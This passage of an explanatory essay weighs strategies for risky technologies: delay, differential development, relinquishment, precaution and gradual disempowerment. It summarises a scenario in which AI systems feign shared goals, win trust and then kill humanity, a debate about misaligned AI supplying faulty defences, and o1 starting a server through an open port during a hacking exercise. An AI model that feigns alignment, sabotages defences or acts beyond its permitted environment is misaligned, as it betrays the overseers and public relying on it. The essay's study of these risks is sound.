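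Waiting increases exposure to state risks but gives people time to prepare for a step. Suppose that building superintelligence now would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that ten more years of preparation would reduce this to 7%. Suppose also that the wait adds a 1% state risk, perhaps from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which a safe superintelligence would have prevented. If *s* is the added state risk and *p* is the step risk, the total risk is

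1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*).

The delay reduces the total from 10% to about 7.9%. Different assumptions can reverse the result, as these illustrative cases show.

| Case | Added state risk | Step risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Ten-year delay | 1% | 7% | 7.9% |
| Ten-year delay in a more dangerous world | 4% | 7% | 10.7% |
| Ten-year delay with little useful preparation | 1% | 9.5% | 10.4% |
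| Twenty-year delay, with slower progress in the second decade | 2% | 6.5% | 8.4% |

If preparation cuts the step risk to 7%, the delay is worthwhile as long as it adds less than about 3.2% of state risk. If the delay adds 1% of state risk, preparation has to bring the step risk below about 9.1%. The twenty-year delay is better than none but worse than a ten-year one, because the second decade adds more risk than it removes. A delay could even raise the step risk if careful developers waited and careless ones went ahead.

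The calculation counts state risk against delay only because it assumes that superintelligence would end that risk. If the risk of nuclear war and pandemics would stay the same afterwards, waiting would not add to it, and the case for delay would be stronger. The calculation also assumes that humanity makes the transition only once. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, expects that soon after one group builds a superintelligence, others will build cheaper ones with different goals or no safeguards. If so, the danger would continue as long as people could build new systems, and superintelligence would be a state risk as well as a step risk.

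### What to speed up

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) makes the principle easier to apply by sorting technologies by their effect on a particular risk. Some technologies increase the risk, and three kinds can reduce it. Safety technologies make the risky technology itself less dangerous. For example, a genetic change could stop an engineered microbe from surviving outside the laboratory. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, limit the harm without changing the risky technology. Substitute technologies provide a similar benefit with less risk.

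Sandbrink and colleagues' leading example is low-emission energy, which governments and companies have advanced to curb climate change. It shows that people can deliberately alter the relative timing of technologies. This approach works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and alter its timing, and Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. They recommend the approach for generating options for closer study, alongside broader governance.

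Energy is a fairly easy case because scientists can measure emissions, the damage builds up over decades, and a solar panel that arrives late still prevents some warming. But substitutes can bring their own dangers. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, recalls that early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Manufacturers switched to CFCs, which were much safer in a kitchen but damaged the ozone layer. Scientists took decades to understand that damage. The next substitutes, HFCs, did not damage the ozone layer but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

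In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea a more political form that he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Fist, Burga and Hwang (2025), in *Preparing for Launch*, describe it as a broad research programme on defensive technologies that avoids centralised control. Buterin takes the danger of new technology seriously, but he also fears that governments could respond by concentrating power, as they would with a High-tech Panopticon. He would rather protect people directly, or "armor the sheep", than hunt down every attacker. Clean air, fast vaccines and secure software can protect people without surveillance.

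Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, apply similar reasoning to AI. The same general abilities can help someone design a virus or detect one, and break into a computer system or repair it. Which use comes first depends partly on early conditions, because AI improves fastest where training data is plentiful and few slow physical experiments are needed. A government could therefore change the order by collecting data for a defensive use or removing an obstacle to it.

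Fist and colleagues offer American precedents for steering technology. Roosevelt classified fission research in 1942, and the country later tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964, but only five had tested a bomb by then. The US government also sped up the sequencing of the human genome, which put much of the data in the public domain and helped prevent broad patents on it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Operation Warp Speed helped produce a vaccine in about nine months, which they put at more than ten times the normal speed. These cases show that a determined government can change the timing of a technology, but not that it can reliably get a defence ready before the threat, since the Covid vaccine arrived after the virus had spread worldwide.

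Somebody also has to pay for protection against a rare global disaster. This protection benefits everyone, including people who contribute nothing, so companies have little reason to supply enough of it. Nielsen suggests taxing AI developers for the danger they create, but he admits that this danger would be extremely hard to price. Even for carbon dioxide, where the science is far more mature, the official American estimate of the damage per tonne was roughly $50 under Obama, less than $10 under Trump and over $200 under Biden.

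### Can protection keep up?

Better timing helps only if an effective defence is possible. In biology the attacker seems to have the advantage. RAND's *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Aveggio, Patel, Nevo and Webster, identifies five broad asymmetries. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of the study, describes them as follows:

- **Speed.** A released pathogen multiplies exponentially, while a vaccine has to go through discovery, testing, approval, manufacture and distribution.
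- **Cost.** Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Vaccines, stockpiles and response teams cost billions, and the bills never stop.
- **Choice.** There are more than 1,500 known human pathogens, plus countless possible variants. An attacker needs only one, and picks the time and place.
- **Failure.** An attacker can fail repeatedly and try again. A single failure by defenders could be catastrophic.
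- **Access.** Defenders have more money, better laboratories and open scientific exchange, while attackers have to work in secret.

Of the five factors, only access favours the defenders, and that advantage may shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes expertise easier to obtain. But a count of four to one doesn't measure how large each advantage is, and some of the advantages depend on the kind of defence. Air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps work against many airborne pathogens that nobody has identified yet, and people can install them years before an attack. Such defences would remove much of the attackers' advantage in speed and choice. Attackers also can't fail as freely as the list implies, because a failed attempt may lead the police to them.

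Defences against particular diseases look more fragile. Bostrom reports that Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed half of the vaccinated animals. According to *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also sees an asymmetry between attack and defence in biology, but thinks future technology might shift the balance towards defence.

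Defenders have more reason for hope with software. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In its simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered flaws, growing investment helps attackers at first, then helps defenders once investment is high enough. Extra resources initially let an attacker exploit gaps in the defence, but with enough investment the defender can close them.

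A simplified version of the software case shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability *q*, independently, and the defenders fix every flaw they find. On average the attackers end up with

100 × *q*(1 − *q*)

flaws that they can use. That is 9 if each side finds 10% of the flaws, 25 if each finds half, and about 1 if each finds 99%. But one flaw may be all an attacker needs. Even at 99%, there is a 63% chance that at least one usable flaw remains, and the chance doesn't fall below 10% until both sides find about 99.9%. Programmers also keep adding new code with new flaws in it.

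AI systems were already doing this work in 2025. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, they found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. This is encouraging, but the systems found more flaws than they fixed, and an attacker doesn't have to fix anything. Users also have to install the fixes. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, but the attack still hit more than 200,000 computers two months later. So a protective technology can exist before the danger arrives and still not be in place.

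Fire safety shows how expensive successful protection can be. *Total Cost of Fire in the United States* (Zhuang, Payyappalli and colleagues, 2017) puts the total cost of fire, including both protection and losses, at about 1.9% of GDP. Figures cited by Nielsen for 2014 put protection at $273 billion and losses at $55 billion. Americans spent about five dollars on protection for every dollar of damage, even though people have studied fire for millennia, and anyone can still start one for free. By comparison, Fist and colleagues put funding for technical research on AI safety at roughly $100 million a year, about what the United States spent on fire protection every three hours in 2014.

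### When AI builds the defences

Buterin's hopes for defence led him in 2025 to dispute *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and several colleagues. In one ending, AI systems that only pretend to share human goals win the trust of their developer and the US government, then wipe out humanity with a biological weapon. Buterin replied that a world with such advanced technology would also have far better defences. He argued that if the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

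Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that armour is preferable where it is feasible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armour. For superintelligence, he thinks the best strategy is to ensure the most powerful systems have acceptable goals. Abram Demski, commenting on the same page, adds that AI would also develop the defences in this scenario, so if the best systems were working together against people, they could supply defences that didn't work.

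Tom Davidson, another commenter, is more optimistic. He thinks human experts could draw up their own list of promising defences and become suspicious if an AI kept missing good ideas. He also thinks defenders could safely be six months behind, because an attacker would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. Kokotajlo fears that even a six-month lag would be too long. They disagree largely about whether several independent AI developers will stay near the frontier, and whether any of them will have a trustworthy system. More filters and vaccines would help whether Davidson or Kokotajlo is right.

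### Knowledge that serves both sides

Critics of differential development doubt that anyone can separate protective knowledge from dangerous knowledge. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Nielsen argues that people couldn't have had the benefits without the danger. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can ever separate them.

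This is a good reason not to try to steer basic physics, but a weaker reason not to steer its applications. Transistors and atomic bombs share some theory, but only the bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Governments have controlled those materials for decades while transistors spread around the world. Controlling materials would fail if an AI discovered something like Bostrom's "easy nukes", which could be made from common materials.

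### Who knows the right order?

Experts disagree about which inventions are protective. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield looked defensive, but many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely and might provoke the Soviet Union into acting rashly. Nielsen has heard some people call devices that connect brains to computers "obviously" defensive, because they might help humans keep up with AI, and others call them "obviously" offensive, because companies or governments might use them to control people. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting, but Nielsen expects that by default it would increase risk.

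Bostrom concedes that the principle is hard to apply, and cites the social scientist David Collingridge. Collingridge's dilemma is that people can't easily foresee a technology's effects while it is new, and can't easily change it once it is established. As a partial answer, Nielsen suggests re-examining each judgement regularly, getting independent assessments from people with different backgrounds, and studying which past technologies had surprising consequences. Favouring protection that would help against many threats also reduces the need for foresight. Better air filtration, for example, would be useful against a natural pandemic, an accident or an attack, so its value doesn't depend on knowing which will come first.

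### When protective work speeds up the danger

Protective research can also create the danger it is meant to prevent. In 2001, letters containing anthrax were sent to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army biodefence researcher. Nielsen also describes a project that searches for animal viruses capable of causing pandemics and publishes a list of them ranked by threat. The list may help people develop vaccines, but it could also help an attacker choose one of the viruses.

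Nielsen makes a similar charge against AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that Paul Christiano began developing in the mid-2010s. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This made chatbots much politer and helped ChatGPT succeed, and that success set off a heavily funded race towards superintelligence. Nielsen thinks such work makes AI easier to sell without protecting the world from the knowledge a superintelligence would provide. Militaries and criminals could also adapt the same methods to build systems with very different goals.

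It is uncertain how much the method changed the timing. Christiano argued in 2023 that simpler techniques would have worked nearly as well, so companies could have built useful chatbots without it. Nielsen argues that companies already have good commercial reasons to fund alignment, so an extra researcher would usually do more good elsewhere, though he doesn't say that alignment is unnecessary. He recommends asking whether a project makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens governance and defences in the rest of society.

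The AI researcher Steve Byrnes objects that alignment would be the central problem if a single superintelligence came to dominate the world. Nielsen agrees that such a system would need to be aligned, but thinks alignment work has probably brought superintelligence closer. The choice between their views depends on whether commercial alignment research will be good enough by the time anyone builds a superintelligence. If it won't be, an additional alignment researcher may be worth having even if their work somewhat speeds up AI development.

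## The view that some technologies should not be built

Better timing can't help if no adequate defence will ever exist, or if the defence would be as dangerous as the threat. People who believe this about a technology usually favour relinquishment, a deliberate decision not to develop it. The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) made the best-known case for it in *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy did not oppose technology in general; he had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist.

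### Joy's argument

Joy was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Building nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large programmes. He expected that people would be able to use the new technologies with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large facilities, and he called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". The products of these technologies could also copy themselves, so one machine or organism could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Because ideas can be copied freely, while uranium has to be mined and refined, Joy concluded that the only realistic option was to limit the pursuit of the knowledge.

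Joy reached this conclusion partly by ruling out the alternatives. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular nanotechnology, had proposed protective nanomachines that would work like an immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that they might attack the biosphere itself, as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. He thought that shields against engineered organisms and robots would be at least as dangerous as the threats. That is plausible for defences that copy themselves, but the argument doesn't apply to defences that can't, such as air filters.

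Joy's forecasts have a mixed record. He thought a breakthrough in nanomachines that could assemble other objects was quite likely by about 2020, but nobody has built such a machine. AI has come much closer to his expectations. But training the most capable systems takes thousands of specialised chips, so AI does not yet match his description of a technology that needs only knowledge.

Some critics rejected relinquishment on principle. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply by a founder of the transhumanist Extropy Institute, placed Joy in a long line of "theocrats, autocrats, and technocrats" who had attacked the pursuit of knowledge. Another reply, MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), called it arrogant to think that human logic could anticipate the effects of research. But if that is beyond human logic, nobody can be confident that the research is safe.

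### A whole field or a single branch

Joy wanted to limit "certain kinds of knowledge", a phrase that doesn't specify how much people would have to give up. General relinquishment would end a whole field, such as genetic engineering, along with its crops and medicines, while a narrower version would end only one branch, such as work towards mirror bacteria. Joy's position was closer to the narrower version than his title suggests. He thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing, and his main fear about genetic engineering was that someone would make a plague.

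Joy's favourite precedent for giving up a single branch of a technology was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons while continuing other work in microbiology. As Joy tells it, the Americans realised that these weapons would take an enormous effort to create, but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. A leading country may therefore make itself safer by not developing such weapons first, even if some rivals cheat, as the Soviet Union did.

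Giving up only one branch of technology means losing fewer benefits, but inspectors must be able to tell forbidden work from permitted work. Joy recognised that this would be harder than for nuclear weapons, because nuclear tests release radioactivity that other countries can measure. A laboratory that makes a virus more dangerous may look much like one that studies vaccines. Companies would also have to let inspectors see commercial secrets. Joy wanted new protections for those secrets, and a code of conduct under which scientists would report violations even at great personal sacrifice.

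### The value of waiting

Delaying a technology can make sense even if its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions about wild land that nobody could restore after developing it. They found that people who expect to learn more about the land's value should be more reluctant to develop it than people who ignore that prospect. This result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, because leaving the land wild keeps both options open. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year.

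Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of causing permanent harm. If it is safe, it will provide 20 units of benefit in the first decade and 100 units afterwards. If it is dangerous, it will do 500 units of harm no matter when people build it. After ten years of research, people will know whether it is safe.

| Choice | Result if safe (90%) | Result if dangerous (10%) | Expected result |
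|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 120 | −500 | 58 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait ten years, learn nothing, then build | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| Wait ten years, learn the truth, then decide | 100 | 0 | 90 |

If people had to choose now or never, they should build, because building has an expected value of 58 and never building has a value of zero. But waiting to learn the truth has an expected value of 90. Waiting gives up an expected 18 units of early benefit (0.9 × 20) and avoids an expected loss of 50 (0.1 × 500), so it is better than building now by 32.

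*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) compares two ways economists measure the value of keeping a choice open. The quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has waited, here 90 − 40 = 50. The option value more familiar from finance is the net gain from waiting, here 32.

The OECD notes that quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The learning can be imperfect. In this example, waiting would still be better as long as research detected more than 36% of dangerous technologies and raised no false alarms. But if the benefit in the first decade were more than about 56 units, building at once would be better. Waiting also has little value if the only way to discover the danger is to build the technology.

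The example supports delaying a technology but not banning it permanently, because never building it is worth nothing. Waiting is valuable because it keeps open the choice of whether to build, and a ban that nobody could lift would remove that choice.

### Precaution and ruin

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has turned this reasoning into a rule for regulators, the "Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle". Under this principle, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should be willing to pay something to keep the option of preventing it.

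Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, warns that irreversibility alone proves little, because every loss of time is irreversible. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back, and if an oil project starts five years late, people never get back the use of the oil during those years. Sunstein thinks environmentalists who call a harm irreversible usually mean either that it closes off options they want to keep open or that it destroys something, such as a species, that no other good could replace. Human extinction would be irreversible in both senses.

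Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) adds a principle for catastrophes, partly because people tend not to appreciate the expected value of enormous losses. For example, a 1% chance of killing everyone means about 82 million expected deaths.

Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues take a stricter position in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They reserve the principle for harms that could spread through an entire system and end in total, irreversible ruin. In those cases they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to act and reject ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because repeatedly taking a small risk of ruin makes ruin nearly certain. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops, which can spread, but not to nuclear power on a modest scale, because its accidents stay comparatively local.

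The repeated-risk argument is much weaker if the risk shrinks over time or comes from one shared cause. Farmers have grown genetically modified crops on a vast scale since the 1990s without any sign of ruin. That record would be reassuring if the main danger were a flaw common to all such crops, but less so if the danger were a harm that built up slowly or came from a new kind of crop.

A strict precautionary rule can also forbid every available choice. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts weak versions, which let regulators act without decisive evidence of harm, but objects to versions that require proof of safety. If nobody can prove that either using a new vaccine or going without it is safe, such a rule forbids both.

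Supporters can reply that the rule still gives clear guidance when one option carries a much higher risk of ruin than the other. If building a machine carries a 5% risk of extinction and leaving it unbuilt carries a 0.1% risk, the rule favours leaving it unbuilt. But people then need estimates of both risks, which the strict rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Prohibiting superintelligence for now

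The most prominent current proposal for relinquishment concerns superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who co-founded and lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out their reasoning, which has five main steps:

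1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system gives good answers, but nobody can predict its behaviour reliably by examining the numbers.
2. Training shapes behaviour without directly installing the intended goals. Evolution favoured humans who sought energy-rich food, but it did so by making them enjoy sweetness, and they eventually invented sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. An AI trained to please people could similarly end up with goals that have little to do with their welfare.
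3. Capable systems will pursue their goals persistently. OpenAI's o1 model, during a hacking exercise, found that the organisers had failed to start one of the servers. It got in through an open port and started the server itself.
4. A superintelligence could destroy people without any malice. Humans destroy orangutans' habitat because they want the land, not because they hate orangutans.
5. Humans would lose a conflict with it. Nobody can predict each move of the chess program Stockfish, but anyone can predict that it will beat a human.

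The o1 case is evidence of persistence at an assigned task, which is different from pursuing a goal nobody intended. A reviewer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the book's central thesis unproven. The reviewer thinks the thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

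People can support prohibition without sharing the book's near-certainty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, note that many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10%. The researchers consider even that unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against events that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

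Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement led by the United States and China. It would last until people could develop superintelligence safely, which could take decades. It would prohibit training any AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are powerful AI chips, outside monitored facilities. The agreement would also restrict research that could bring superintelligence closer with less computing power. The researchers acknowledge that the world would lose some benefits of AI, that the agreement could help authoritarians, and that governments aren't yet willing to sign it.

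In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, released a much shorter appeal, which has attracted broader support. Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and under control, and the public firmly supports it. The first signers included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The institute later counted more than 130,000 signatures.

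*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans in the institute's own poll wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. The call's signers disagree about what it asks for. The AI researcher Stuart Russell describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures, not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signer, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal demand for a global ban.

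Many signers want powerful AI tools for medicine and science, so they see the prohibition as giving up only one branch of AI, but enforcing it could require giving up much more. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models released in 2025, each took at least four times the training computation that Scher and colleagues would allow. People could keep using existing models, but developers couldn't train new ones above the limit. The proposed limit is so low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

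### People who die waiting

Delay also harms people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence might cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest model asks what would maximise the life expectancy of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, they would die only at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds and have about 1,400 years left. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it increases life expectancy when

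(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If a successful superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows for the possibility that waiting makes the launch safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. His equations imply that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

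(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

With his death rates, the threshold is about 19% if safety work reduces the risk by a tenth each year, and about 3% if it halves the risk each year. At the slower rate, a project that began with a 50% risk would wait about nine years.

The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom converts 40 years of life expectancy into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the population. At that rate, the threshold falls from 19% to about 6%, though it would rise as today's population aged.

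The model also leaves out future generations. Bostrom notes that if they count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it reduces existential risk, as he argued in 2003. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he wouldn't endorse the paper's narrow viewpoint as his overall view.

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence now and no superintelligence ever are not the only options. They think a rushed superintelligence would kill the sick people it was supposed to save. Ordinary medical research and specialised AI could continue during a ban, and people who died in the meantime could have their brains preserved in the hope of later revival. They add that nobody has asked the dying or their families whether they want to take this risk.

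Nobody has revived a preserved brain, so that option is highly speculative. Progress against ageing would matter more, and Bostrom agrees that it could justify a much longer wait. He calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years could lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten does now. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept his life-expectancy test and still oppose a launch, because they think the risk is close to 100%.

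### A pause that never ends

Bostrom also worries that a temporary ban could become permanent. When the planned launch date arrived, the people in charge might decide "not today", and do the same at every later date. If they were usually healthy and not very old, they would lose little by waiting. The result would be permanent stagnation, which he counts as an existential catastrophe.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that never creating smarter-than-human minds would be a great tragedy. A ban is easier to reverse than extinction, because later generations can repeal it. But the October statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists had reached consensus, and a worldwide enforcement system might become hard to dismantle. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcement may require military force. They suggest eighty years might be long enough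 to prepare.

Bostrom favors developing very powerful AI quickly, then pausing for months or perhaps a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the system itself. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, before AI can automate AI research, because they fear that such automation could make progress too fast to control. Researchers would probably learn more under Bostrom's plan, but it depends on developers being able to stop just before full deployment, when competition may be most intense.

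## The view that irreversible harm builds up gradually

Some researchers think an irreversible catastrophe may be more likely to come from many tolerable harms than from a single fatal invention. These harms could add up until a society can't recover from a shock, or until people no longer have the power to change its direction. Proposals to ban, delay or reorder technologies may miss this danger because they usually assume that someone can identify the dangerous technology. A regulator who checked each new product separately, for example, might approve them all without noticing their combined effect.

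### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligence seizes the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

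Her method is systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. A disturbance begins in one place, perhaps with an error in a trading program, and spreads to whatever depends on it. Feedback can then amplify it, as when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Eventually the system may reach a threshold where a small push causes a large, sudden change.

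The event that triggers a catastrophe can be misleading about its cause. Suppose a hypothetical society can absorb a shock of 100 units, and each year new harms remove 5 units of this capacity while repairs restore 3. A shock of 50 units would be survivable for the first 25 years and ruinous after that. People would probably blame the shock, but the society could have survived it if repairs had kept pace with the harms.

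Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments struggle to restore order because people no longer trust what they hear, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

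Blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the scenario doesn't show how much the earlier erosion matters. The claim that the collapse would be permanent also needs more support. Past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and Kasirzadeh answers this objection by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. Covid-19 is evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but it doesn't show that societies can't recover. She claims only that the accumulative hypothesis is no less plausible than the decisive one, and she wants researchers to test it with simulations.

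### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, think that slow or indirect routes to extinction may be more likely than spectacular ones. They borrow a formula from disaster research:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

The hazard is the outside source of harm. Vulnerability is a weakness that lets the hazard do damage, and exposure is the extent of contact between the two. An earthquake is a hazard, but it kills few people if the buildings are strong or if hardly anyone lives near the fault.

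One vulnerability on their list is the world's reliance on a few uniform staple crops. With invented figures, the formula works like this:

1. **Hazard:** each year there is a 2% chance that a new disease will appear that attacks one particular crop variety.
2. **Exposure:** that variety supplies 20% of the world's food.
3. **Vulnerability:** the disease would destroy half of the crop, because the plants are genetically alike and farmers have little resistant seed.

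An outbreak would therefore destroy 10% of the world's food (0.2 × 0.5), and the expected loss is 0.2% a year. Now suppose the variety yields so well that farmers plant more of it, until it supplies 60% of the world's food. Seed banks also close, so an outbreak would destroy 80% of the crop, or 48% of the world's food (0.6 × 0.8). The disease is no more likely than before, and nobody has invented anything dangerous.

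The formula also suggests remedies that don't require predicting the disease. Farmers could plant several varieties, and governments could store seed and food. Liu and colleagues distinguish weaknesses that people fail to fix, such as the lack of a food source for a volcanic winter, from those they create through negligence or on purpose. For example, intelligence services sometimes keep quiet about flaws in critical software so they can exploit them.

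Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reducing vulnerability would not help against a physics experiment that destroyed the Earth. The formula also does not account for whether harm is permanent. Losing 48% of the world's food would be horrific, but survivors could plant something else the next year.

### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how permanent harm could occur without anything collapsing. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people both because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't function without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed, but AI could gradually end it.

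In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI could do the work better and more cheaply, companies that kept human staff would lose business to those that didn't. Employers might also stop training people for jobs they expected AI to take over, which would speed up the change.

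Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to today's "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to answer to their citizens. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because Norway was already a stable democracy when it began producing oil and has remained one. But a state with automated police would not need people to police it, as even the most autocratic oil state still does.

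Culture has a similar limit, because an ideology that destroys its followers tends to die out with them. That limit would disappear if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves. An early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a short prompt could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

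Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these systems would correct each other. They argue that if a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. AI companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

The result could be "relative disempowerment", in which people live well but have little say over the future. In "absolute disempowerment", they can't meet their basic needs even though the economy is booming, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar sequence, from widespread use of AI to lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive. That sequence would happen only if most people owned little of the new wealth and governments failed to share it. The argument for relative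 disempowerment is stronger, because people could lose their say over the future even if governments did share the wealth.

### Competition that nobody can halt

Kulveit and colleagues cite Bostrom's 2002 description of a "whimper" as a forerunner of their idea. He warned that certain kinds of evolutionary competition could be difficult or impossible to stop once they had begun, so the only practical way to avoid the outcome might be never to start them. In one of his cases, a race to settle space, settlers who spent everything on launching more probes would spread fastest and could use up resources that others would have put to better use.

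Companies and states that hand decisions to AI could be under similar pressure. As in Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerabilities, each would have ordinary reasons for its choice and little reason to hold back alone. But the whimper Bostrom describes begins in an advanced future civilisation. Gradual disempowerment could begin with today's institutions, so it is more urgent but also easier to stop. Nobody could recall a fleet of probes already light years away, but governments can regulate the companies on their territory and make treaties with each other.

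### How a society could lock itself in

Lock-in could also happen because someone wanted to prevent change. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an institution could pursue almost any fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

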